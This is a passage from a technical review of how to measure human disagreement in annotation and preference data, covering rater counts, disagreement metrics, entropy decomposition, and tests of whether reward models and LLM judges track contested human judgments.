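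Adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers, a simple form of shrinkage, made estimates from ten votes match the distribution almost as well as estimates from 100. It did not significantly improve the ranking. This fits the beta-binomial model, in which shrinkage corrects the size of the estimates without changing their order. Adding a whole vote to each answer made the results worse when there were only three real votes.

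A model learns from many items at once, so errors in the individual estimates can partly cancel. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found that soft labels from about six raters per image were enough to improve how well models of handwritten digits matched human uncertainty. Each rater answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9, so their answers gave much more information than six ordinary votes.

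### Graded ratings

When raters give scores instead of votes, variance is a natural measure of disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of raters minus one. This removes the bias, and for votes coded 0 and 1 it gives half of D̂.

Variance can't tell one extreme dissenter from two opposed camps. Standard tests for two peaks don't help much, because they are unstable with around five ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an Opposition Index, which sorts the ratings into low, middle and high:

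index = 2 × min(share low, share high) × (1 − share middle)

This measure is 1 when half the raters are at each end and 0 when one end is empty. Another measure, nDFU, tests for a second peak in the ratings. If there is only one peak, the frequencies never rise moving away from the most common rating. nDFU therefore takes the largest rise between neighbouring ratings in that direction and divides it by the frequency of the most common rating. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses nDFU to study polarized comments.

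The three measures can put the same items in three different orders. In these invented examples, five people rate an item from 0 to 4, with 0 and 1 counting as low and 3 and 4 as high:

| Ratings | Variance | Opposition Index | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0 |

Variance is highest for the item with a lone dissenter. nDFU and the Opposition Index both pick out the second item, although its two camps are only two points apart. They differ on the third, where opinion is spread evenly and nDFU finds no camps. For preference data, variance suits a developer who wants to know how far a typical user will be from the average. The Opposition Index comes closer to measuring whether some people want what others reject, provided that the cut-offs for low and high are meaningful.

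Small samples distort both measures of camps. If a population is divided equally between the two extremes, its true Opposition Index is 1, but samples of four raters give 0.625 on average. nDFU is undefined for two raters, and with three to five, a chance gap in the ratings can register as a valley between two peaks. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliably tracing polarization to particular groups takes up to about 20 raters per comment.

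### More raters or more items?

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 votes. In the beta-binomial example above, collecting four votes on each of 250 items estimates the dataset's average D with a standard error of 0.018. The standard error rises to 0.026 with 20 votes on each of 50 items, and to 0.053 with 100 votes on each of ten. Three to five raters per item is close to optimal for estimating this average. One rater per item is useless, because measuring disagreement requires at least two votes on the same item. To learn which particular items divide people, the developer needs many more votes on each item and has to accept fewer items.

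Studies of how to tell a better model from a worse one have reached conflicting conclusions about whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on real datasets and compared a model that matched human responses perfectly with a slightly distorted copy. Five to ten responses per item were often too few to detect the difference reliably, and for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings of competing systems than two ratings on half as many documents. That study had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test anything like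 20 or 100.

Much of the conflict comes from what each test measures. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and found that the best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing the full spread of answers worked with 1,000 ratings, 100 for each of ten conversations. Measuring accuracy against the majority label took 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation. On a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, one rater per comment was enough to measure accuracy, but it took 2,500 comments.

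They also found that treating every rating as independent makes results look more certain than they are, because the same people rate many items. The standard errors above also assume independence, so they are too small for a project with a small team of raters. Correcting them requires separating the habits of raters from the properties of items across the whole dataset, which can be done with generalizability theory.

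There is less evidence about training data. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues that favoured single labels on more items. Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so those results don't show whether it would have been better to collect the extra votes on new items. A developer who wants to measure disagreement as well as train on the data could collect a few votes on every item and 20 or more on a random subset. The subset would show whether the curve used for shrinkage fits, and how far to trust a 4–0 vote on the other items.

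## What a model's uncertainty measures

Collecting 20 or more votes on every item is expensive, but a trained model can estimate its uncertainty on each one with very little computation. Researchers compute these estimates in at least five ways. Each measures something different, and none equals human disagreement without further assumptions.

### Five kinds of model uncertainty

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The entropy of those probabilities is high when many continuations are plausible. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that this entropy ignores meaning, so two synonyms count as separate options. Semantic entropy is a common remedy. Researchers sample several answers to one prompt, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups.

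Both versions can be high when nobody disagrees. A model asked for a poem, for example, writes a different one each time. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that semantic entropy is high whenever a model gives diverse valid answers. The opposite failure occurs when a model always answers a contested question the same way. A model trained to decline to take sides on abortion gives nearly the same reply every time, so the entropy is close to zero, although people disagree about the question and may disagree about the reply. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a factual version of this problem, in which five sampled answers are all wrong in the same way and the semantic entropy is exactly zero.

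A model can give similar responses even to an open-ended prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 100 such prompts from every model they tested. They compared the meaning of the responses on a scale where randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Some of that similarity comes from the shared topic, but when they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were variations on a river or a weaver. Human raters often disagree when they judge pairs of responses to prompts like these.

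Researchers disagree on what to call this kind of uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* classes it as aleatoric because it comes from randomness in sampling, while *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* classes it as epistemic because it comes from the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Under either label, it is variation in what one model writes, not in what people prefer.

**A predicted preference near 0.5.** A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer. Some developers use the gap between the two responses' scores as their measure of uncertainty, but a small gap can mean either that the model has learned that people are split or that it has failed to learn that they agree. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two clouds of labelled points and a test point halfway between them. As the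 clouds move together, the model's ignorance about the test point falls and the real overlap between the labels rises, yet a single model's prediction stays evenly split between the labels throughout.

The prediction also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.88 but leaves every ranking unchanged, so a developer who checks only accuracy won't notice the change.

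Anything that makes training runs turn out differently can increase the spread of an ensemble. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a response naming the creators of Superman, even though the subject is not divisive. The researchers attribute the variation mainly to limited data and randomness in training.

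Some of the spread in the models' scores may not affect predictions, because a prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. It is safer to measure how much the models differ on that gap. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* limit the problem with a penalty that pulls the sum of each item's two scores towards zero.

Developers also use language models to judge which of two responses is better, asking either one model repeatedly or several models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had each of two OpenAI models judge 29 comparisons 50 times apiece. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a comparison differed from its most common verdict on that comparison. On about three in ten comparisons, the model gave the same verdict every time.

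Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, and when the judges scored the responses separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. Many of the changed verdicts therefore probably reflect near-ties in the judge's assessment. The changes also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words. Setting it to zero reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Human raters have no temperature setting, so the rate of changed verdicts doesn't directly measure how often they disagree.

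Using several judges replaces some of this sampling noise with differences between models. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the comparisons. But judges may agree only because their developers trained them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give very similar responses, and warn that a group of models may be less diverse than it seems. Model judges can also disagree with people even when people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so human disagreement could explain little of the mismatch between those raters and two model judges.

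**Stated confidence.** A developer can prompt a model to state its confidence, but the reply is generated text with no guaranteed link to what the model has learned. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model, asked about its confidence, produced an apology and another made-up answer. The usual question, how confident the model is in its answer, also doesn't measure human disagreement, because high confidence can be justified when the answer describes both sides of a debate that divides people.

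Banerjee and colleagues asked language models about disagreement directly. They told three models to represent a diverse population and score a text's aesthetic value as a range between 1 and 100, with a wider range if people were likely to disagree. They treated every score in the range as equally likely, which gives a variance of (b − a)²/12 for a range from a to b. A range from 40 to 70 has a variance of 75, or a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. This variance is a forecast of human disagreement, but the experiment took the midpoint of each range as the true score, so it did not test whether the ranges matched people's ratings.

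### Dividing entropy into two parts

An ensemble makes it possible to separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a patient's bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, so that doctors would disagree about it, or the correct diagnosis may be clear to doctors but not to the model.

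Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m gives response A a probability p_m. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities and H(p) be the entropy of a two-way vote with shares p and 1 − p. The ensemble's total uncertainty is H(p̄). To split this total, we treat each member as an equally likely hypothesis about how people vote. If member m is right, the uncertainty left in the next vote is H(p_m). The average of H(p_m) over the members, called the expected entropy, is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

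The rest is the mutual information between the vote and the choice of member, written I. It measures how much finding out which member is right would tell us about the vote, on average, and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Its definition compares each member's prediction with the ensemble's average prediction:

I = average over m of [ p_m log₂(p_m / p̄) + (1 − p_m) log₂((1 − p_m) / (1 − p̄)) ]

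Each logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms. The terms containing log₂ p_m and log₂(1 − p_m) average to minus the expected entropy. In the remaining terms, averaging replaces p_m with p̄ and leaves −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄), which is H(p̄). Therefore I = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m), or

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I

total = aleatoric estimate + epistemic estimate

Variance divides in the same way: p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p_m(1 − p_m) plus the variance of p_m across members. Three ensembles show what the entropy formula does, with all entropies in bits:

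| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The ensembles in the top two rows make the same average prediction, and a single model with that prediction would look identical in both cases. Dividing the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts distinguishes a predicted split among people from a conflict between confident members. If people are in fact evenly split in the bottom row, the true entropy of their votes is 1 bit, so the aleatoric estimate of 0.29 is far too low. The epistemic estimate of zero does not reveal the error, because every member has made the same mistake.

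The members of an ensemble can also all predict 0.5 and be wrong. If they have learned nothing that separates the two responses, they may all give both responses similar scores even though people strongly prefer one.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra but object to reading the two parts this way. In one of their examples, the model's belief about a probability is spread uniformly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the formula assigns 0.72 bits of it to aleatoric uncertainty, although the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The aleatoric estimate is an average over what the model currently believes, so any ignorance affects it too. Wimmer and colleagues stress that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the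 true value. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a related argument that aleatoric uncertainty can't be measured until epistemic uncertainty is low enough.

### Randomness in the vote or in the score

For reward models, the division also depends on where a developer puts the randomness. *RewardUQ* treats each score as fixed and the vote as random, so all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the vote. With unlimited data, the uncertainty about r_A and r_B would shrink to zero even for an item that splits people evenly. The split would appear as two equal scores, each known precisely. *RewardUQ* can therefore treat the spread of scores across an ensemble as purely epistemic. A wide spread means that the model needs more data, and does not indicate whether people disagree.

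Other researchers make the scores random, drawing R_A and R_B from normal distributions before tossing the coin. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model of this kind, which predicts a variance for each score. The extra noise pulls the probability of a vote for A towards 0.5. If A leads by 2 points on average, that probability is 0.88 with fixed scores and about 0.73 when each score has a standard deviation of 2.

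Fixed scores only 1 point apart also give 0.73. The two accounts predict the same votes on that item, so separate votes on it can't show which is right, however many are collected. A developer can tell them apart only by making an assumption about scores across different items. "Reward uncertainty" still means different things in the two accounts. In *RewardUQ* it is missing knowledge, and in the alternative it can include real variation in the judgments behind the votes.

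The difference helps explain one of Sun and colleagues' experiments. They reversed some of the labels in their training data to create artificial conflict, then compared their model with an ensemble of five ordinary reward models. The ensemble's spread did not track the amount of conflict, which they count as a failure. Under *RewardUQ*'s assumptions, this result is roughly what one should expect, because conflicting labels bring the two scores closer together but needn't make the ensemble's members differ about those scores.

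### When the aleatoric part equals disagreement

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that an aleatoric estimate can match the real spread of labels under a condition they call higher-order calibration. Across all the items on which an ensemble makes the same set of predictions, the true shares of people who prefer A must have the same distribution as those predictions. For example, if half the members give A a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, then 99% of people should prefer A on half of those items and 1% should prefer it on the other half.

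The match holds only on average across the group. Suppose half the members give 0.5 and half give 1, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.5 bits. If the condition holds, this is the group's average entropy, but it is wrong for every item, because each item is either evenly split, with 1 bit of entropy, or unanimous, with 0 bits.

Testing the condition requires more than one vote per item. In the X-ray example, half the labels will be positive whether the scans are all ambiguous or an equal mix of clear positives and clear negatives. If two doctors label each scan independently, they will differ half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones. Two votes per item are enough to test an aleatoric estimate based on the chance that two raters differ, but an estimate based on entropy generally needs more.

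For preference data, the aleatoric part equals human disagreement only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail: the model was trained on individual votes, the raters represent the target population, the predictions are calibrated on the relevant kind of prompt, and the ensemble captures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

A model trained on majority labels learns to predict which label won the vote, but not by how much. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on majority labels for facial expressions and another eight on single labels for everyday objects. On 33.5% of the face images and 50.4% of the object images, all eight models chose the same label even though people were split.

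Those figures overstate the problem somewhat. All eight models can choose "sad" while each gives it a probability of only 0.6. Around 50 people labelled each object image, so one careless answer was enough for an image to count as split.

Training on the full votes, as soft labels, doesn't guarantee a better match either. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained emotion classifiers on either majority labels or soft labels, then measured the distance between each model's predictions and the raters' votes, where zero is a perfect match. Three standard methods, including an ensemble, scored between 0.516 and 0.524 with majority labels and slightly worse, between 0.528 and 0.538, with soft labels. This is weak evidence against soft labels in general, because each comment had only three to five raters and the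 researchers trained only the model's final layer.

Even a perfect model of the votes describes only the people who cast them. If 80% of the raters prefer A but the developer's users are evenly split, the model will correctly learn the raters' entropy of 0.72 bits, not the users' entropy of 1 bit. More votes from the same pool would make the model more confident in a figure that is wrong for users. The regional differences in PRISM suggest that such gaps exist, and an ensemble trained on one pool of raters cannot detect them.

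A model's uncertainty also depends on what it is told about each rater. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information a model receives, because two groups of examples that overlap on one feature may separate completely once another is added. Suppose half the population always prefers long answers and half always prefers short ones. A model given only the item should predict 0.5, with 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. If it is also given the rater's group, it can predict every vote and the aleatoric uncertainty disappears, although people disagree as much as before. To measure disagreement, the model has to predict the vote of a random member of the population.

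A reward model is calibrated if, among items where it gives A a probability of 0.7, A receives 70% of the votes. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on every type of prompt. Among those items, A might receive 95% of the votes on factual questions and 45% on questions of style, which averages to 70% if the two types are equally common.

A model's calibration also depends on whether it is tested against majority labels or individual votes. Suppose A wins every contested item by 60 votes to 40. A model that gives A a probability of 1 is perfectly calibrated against the majority labels but overstates A's share of the votes by 40 percentage points. Inoshita and Ueno saw the same tension in their classifiers, where rescaling the models' confidence after training moved calibration to the majority label and closeness to the raters' votes in opposite directions.

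Some evidence suggests that models do worse on contested items. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per response and found that the scores of reward models and judges correlated less well with average human ratings where raters disagreed or the responses were of similar quality. But average ratings vary less among responses of similar quality, which lowers the correlation even if the models are just as accurate. The result is a reason to test calibration separately on contested prompts, but it does not measure how poor calibration is there.

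An ensemble captures a model's ignorance only if its members make different predictions where the model lacks knowledge, and training often makes them too alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks had different weights but made nearly the same predictions, even on unfamiliar data where their errors grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives a mathematical reason why larger systems might have this problem. If each member is an average of many models, the averages become more alike as the number of models in each grows, and the apparent ignorance vanishes even if the averages are wrong.

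Reward-model ensembles are at particular risk. They typically have few members, and according to *RewardUQ*, many ensembles use one pretrained language model for all their members, which differ only in small added components. Every member then has the same gaps in knowledge as the shared model. Sun and colleagues trained their five reward models separately, but all five started from the same language model. The ensemble's spread was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Independent tests would help, because Sun and colleagues were comparing the ensemble with their own method, which did better, and they don't show how much the language model already knew about the supposedly unfamiliar material.

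*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for estimating a language model's ignorance performed well on questions with a single clear answer but close to chance on ambiguous ones. Even when the epistemic and aleatoric parts of uncertainty are both informative, they may not be fully separated. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), the epistemic part rose with raters' disagreement about faces almost as strongly as the aleatoric part did.

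**Raters' own inconsistency.** If all four premises held, the aleatoric part would equal the entropy of one vote from a randomly chosen rater. That still includes raters who would answer differently on another day. The entropy formula makes the problem clear if we replace the members of the ensemble with people. Let p_r be the probability that rater r chooses A, and let p̄ now be the average across raters:

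H(p̄) = average of H(p_r) + mutual information between rater and vote

The average of H(p_r) measures how inconsistent individual raters are, and the mutual information measures lasting differences between them. The total is 1 bit for both the two fixed camps described earlier and the coin-tossers, but it comes entirely from lasting differences in the camps and entirely from inconsistency in the coin-tossers. A model trained to predict a random rater's vote should predict a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

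## Whether a model's uncertainty can stand in for human disagreement

A model's aleatoric uncertainty rarely meets all the conditions for matching human disagreement exactly, but a developer could still use it as a proxy if it is usually high where people disagree and low where they agree. Researchers have tested several kinds of model uncertainty as proxies, with poor results for preferences and better results for some other judgments.

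### The case for the proxy

Ghafouri and colleagues assume a price of 50 cents per judgment. At that price, 20 votes on each of 10,000 items would cost $100,000, far more than running a trained model on them. A model can also assess responses that no rater has seen, including those a language model writes during reinforcement learning.

A model's uncertainty may partly reflect human disagreement. An ambiguous prompt can leave both people and models uncertain about its meaning. Language models are also trained on what people write, so their training data probably includes several competing answers on a contested subject.

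Some evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty can stand in for human disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found nine measures of model uncertainty that correlated especially strongly with the spread of people's answers. These included the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer options and versions of top-k entropy, which counts only the k most likely next tokens. The paper calls this evidence initial and leaves open-ended questions to future work. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) also found that top-k entropy tended to agree with people's uncertainty, but some other strong measures became less human-like as models grew. A measure that works as a proxy on one model therefore needs to be tested again on other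 models.

The argument from shared ambiguity doesn't cover uncertainty that comes from a model's ignorance, or disagreement that comes from people's tastes.

### Measuring the match

Most tests report a correlation between the model's uncertainty and the spread of people's answers. For yes-or-no labels, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses variance correlation, which correlates the variance of people's answers with the variance implied by the model's prediction. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.2, the model's uncertainty accounts for only 4% of the variation in human disagreement.

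Other tests sort items into contested and agreed, and report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen contested item has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect proxy would give 1.

Neither measure shows whether the model's uncertainty is at the right level. Suppose people split 90–10, 80–20 and 60–40 on three texts, and a model gives the majority answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. The model ranks the texts perfectly by how much people disagree, but its probabilities imply almost no disagreement about any of them.

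Noise in the human votes also limits how well a proxy can score. Judging by Kohli's experiment with ChaosNLI, even a proxy that matched the true spread exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.44 with the entropy of three votes. A low correlation can therefore reflect too few votes as well as a bad proxy.

### Reward models and judges on contested preferences

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test on preferences. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on MultiPref or HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or each vote as a separate label. They then measured how strongly each model favoured one response on about 500 held-out items from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models gave to the response they scored higher.

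| Raters' answers | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models favoured one response about as strongly when raters diverged as when they agreed. They gave their highest probabilities where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on all the votes made the models less confident almost everywhere. On MultiPref, the average probability fell by 0.12 on agreed items and 0.14 on diverging ones, too small a difference to tell the two kinds of item apart.

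The models were least confident about ties, which suggests that a small score gap is a better sign of indifference than of conflict. Two nearly identical responses should receive nearly identical scores, and raters will often call them a tie. A long response and a short one are more likely to receive different scores, even though length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in these datasets.

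They then tested whether a small score gap could identify diverging items. The AUC for the Bradley–Terry models was 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Models trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly also reached 0.48 to 0.49. All of these are slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, but with so few test items the standard error is roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The score gap probably carried no usable information about disagreement.

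Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of rewards for each response instead of one score, did better. The best one on MultiPref reached 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a similar model reached 0.582, and a classifier that predicted the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648. They chose the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models. An older distributional design reached 0.549 and 0.573 but chose the preferred response only 53% and 57% of the time. Training these models required paying several raters to vote on each item.

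Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge which response was better, using a standard prompt that allows ties. If its judgments reflected human disagreement, it should have chosen ties more often on items where people disagreed.

| Raters' answers | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
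| Diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner just as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when raters disagreed, but this difference disappeared on items where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Like the reward models, the judge was affected more by ties than by conflict between raters.

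The judge also favored certain kinds of response on contested items. On contested prompts from a collection about harmful requests, when one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, and those that asked for clarification scored 6.94. Asking this judge again might therefore produce the same preference, even where many people hold the opposite one.

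### Newer tests on preferences

Models have improved considerably since Llama-3-8B was released in April 2024. No one appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' full test with a current frontier model, but three papers from 2026 offer related evidence.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, using Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on vote shares had smaller score gaps than models trained on majority labels. Fang and colleagues conclude that a Bradley–Terry model represents disagreement by shrinking the gap. But Zhang and colleagues also saw a general reduction in confidence, and it did not make agreed and contested items easier to tell apart.

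In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a newer distributional model on single responses from HelpSteer2. They drew many rewards for each response and checked whether they fell into separate clusters. This happened for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings spanned at least two points, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness ratings were nearly the same.

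The trend is clear, but if the model were used to flag polarized responses, it would miss 37% of them and flag 38% of the responses whose raters roughly agreed. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, close to the best results from Zhang and colleagues. The two tests used different items and definitions, so the comparison is only rough. Wang and colleagues built their model on a frozen Llama 3 reward model, so their results don't show what a more recent language model could do.

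The third paper, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), examined a panel of 17 model judges on 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The panel's majority verdict contradicted the user's vote 34% of the time. An entropy measure of the panel's uncertainty predicted these mismatches with an AUC of 0.67. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, the same measure reached an AUC of 0.79.

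In the half of Chatbot Arena comparisons with the lowest entropy, the panel still disagreed with the user about 23% of the time. Each comparison has just one vote, so a mismatch could mean that the panel was wrong or that the user had an uncommon taste. Even so, judges can share biases, as Ba and colleagues also warn, so a near-unanimous panel is weak evidence that nearly all users would agree.

### Emotions, political texts and schoolwork

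Tests on other judgments use more recent models and sometimes give better results. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four language models without task-specific training labelled 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions as neutral or as one or more of 27 emotions. Each model gave 40 answers per comment, ten at each of four temperatures. The researchers then compared the entropy of those answers with the entropy of labels from three to five people.

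| Model | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on GoEmotions | 0.47 |

The four untrained models, from four developers, all scored between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, scored twice as high after training on emotion labels from the same dataset. The noise from having so few human votes can't fully explain the four models' low scores, because the same noise affected RoBERTa's score. But the 2,000 comments came from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate its score.

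Even the lower correlations may be higher than they would be for ordinary comments. Inoshita and colleagues oversampled comments with complete agreement or complete disagreement, and those extremes make differences in human disagreement easier to detect.

The models' answers were often wrong even where people agreed. The researchers measured the distance between each model's distribution and the raters' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. For comments that all raters agreed on, the average distance was 0.31 to 0.56 for the untrained models and 0.10 for RoBERTa. The untrained models did best on emotions with obvious verbal signs, such as gratitude, and worst on categories such as approval and realization, which require more inference from context.

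Qwen3-8B's correlation also depended on sampling temperature, at 0.11 with a temperature of zero and 0.21 with higher temperatures, while GPT-5.4-mini's barely changed. A developer who uses the wrong temperature could therefore underestimate how well some models' uncertainty stands in for human disagreement.

A model may also contain more information about disagreement than its output shows. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used a probe, a small predictor that takes a model's internal activity as input. In one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, the probe's correlation with human entropy reached about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The paper calls this an extreme example, so the gap may be smaller in other models.

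*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also found that the relationship between model certainty and human agreement depended on the model. It used BABE, a dataset of news sentences labelled for bias. Raters agreed more on sentences where two of the models, Luna and Sonnet 5, concentrated their probability on one label. For Qwen3-32B the relationship was weaker, and agreement did not rise steadily with the model's certainty.

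The strongest evidence for a proxy comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which replicated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral rhetoric. Its three authors labelled 100 texts from each study, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same written rules. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

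For each text, Nakamura and colleagues estimated the chance that two models would give different answers. They used the plug-in estimate 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes, and reported it separately for the seven studies where the human coders agreed most and the seven where they agreed least.

| Studies | Model disagreement where the three coders agreed | Model disagreement where they split |
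|---|---|---|
| More agreement among coders | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Less agreement among coders | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Compared with texts the coders agreed on, the models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts the coders disagreed on. For most models, answers to these texts were also more likely to change when the prompt changed slightly. Variation across repeated runs of a single model could also signal ambiguity, though it was more informative for some models than others.

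Disagreement among the models matched the level of human disagreement less closely, and the gap was largest in the seven less clear studies, where people disagreed most. In those studies, two human coders gave different labels about 25% of the time, while the published averages imply that two of the 13 models, chosen at random, differed only about 15% of the time. In the clearer studies, the rates were almost equal, at about 13% for people and 12% for models.

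Nakamura and colleagues tested the practical use of the proxy in a follow-up with crowdworkers. For each study, they selected the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Disagreement among the crowdworkers, measured in the same way, was 14 percentage points higher on the second group.

Another experiment helps explain why the proxy worked so well here. The researchers rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, although two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement apparently came from unclear rules, which made the same items hard for both people and models.

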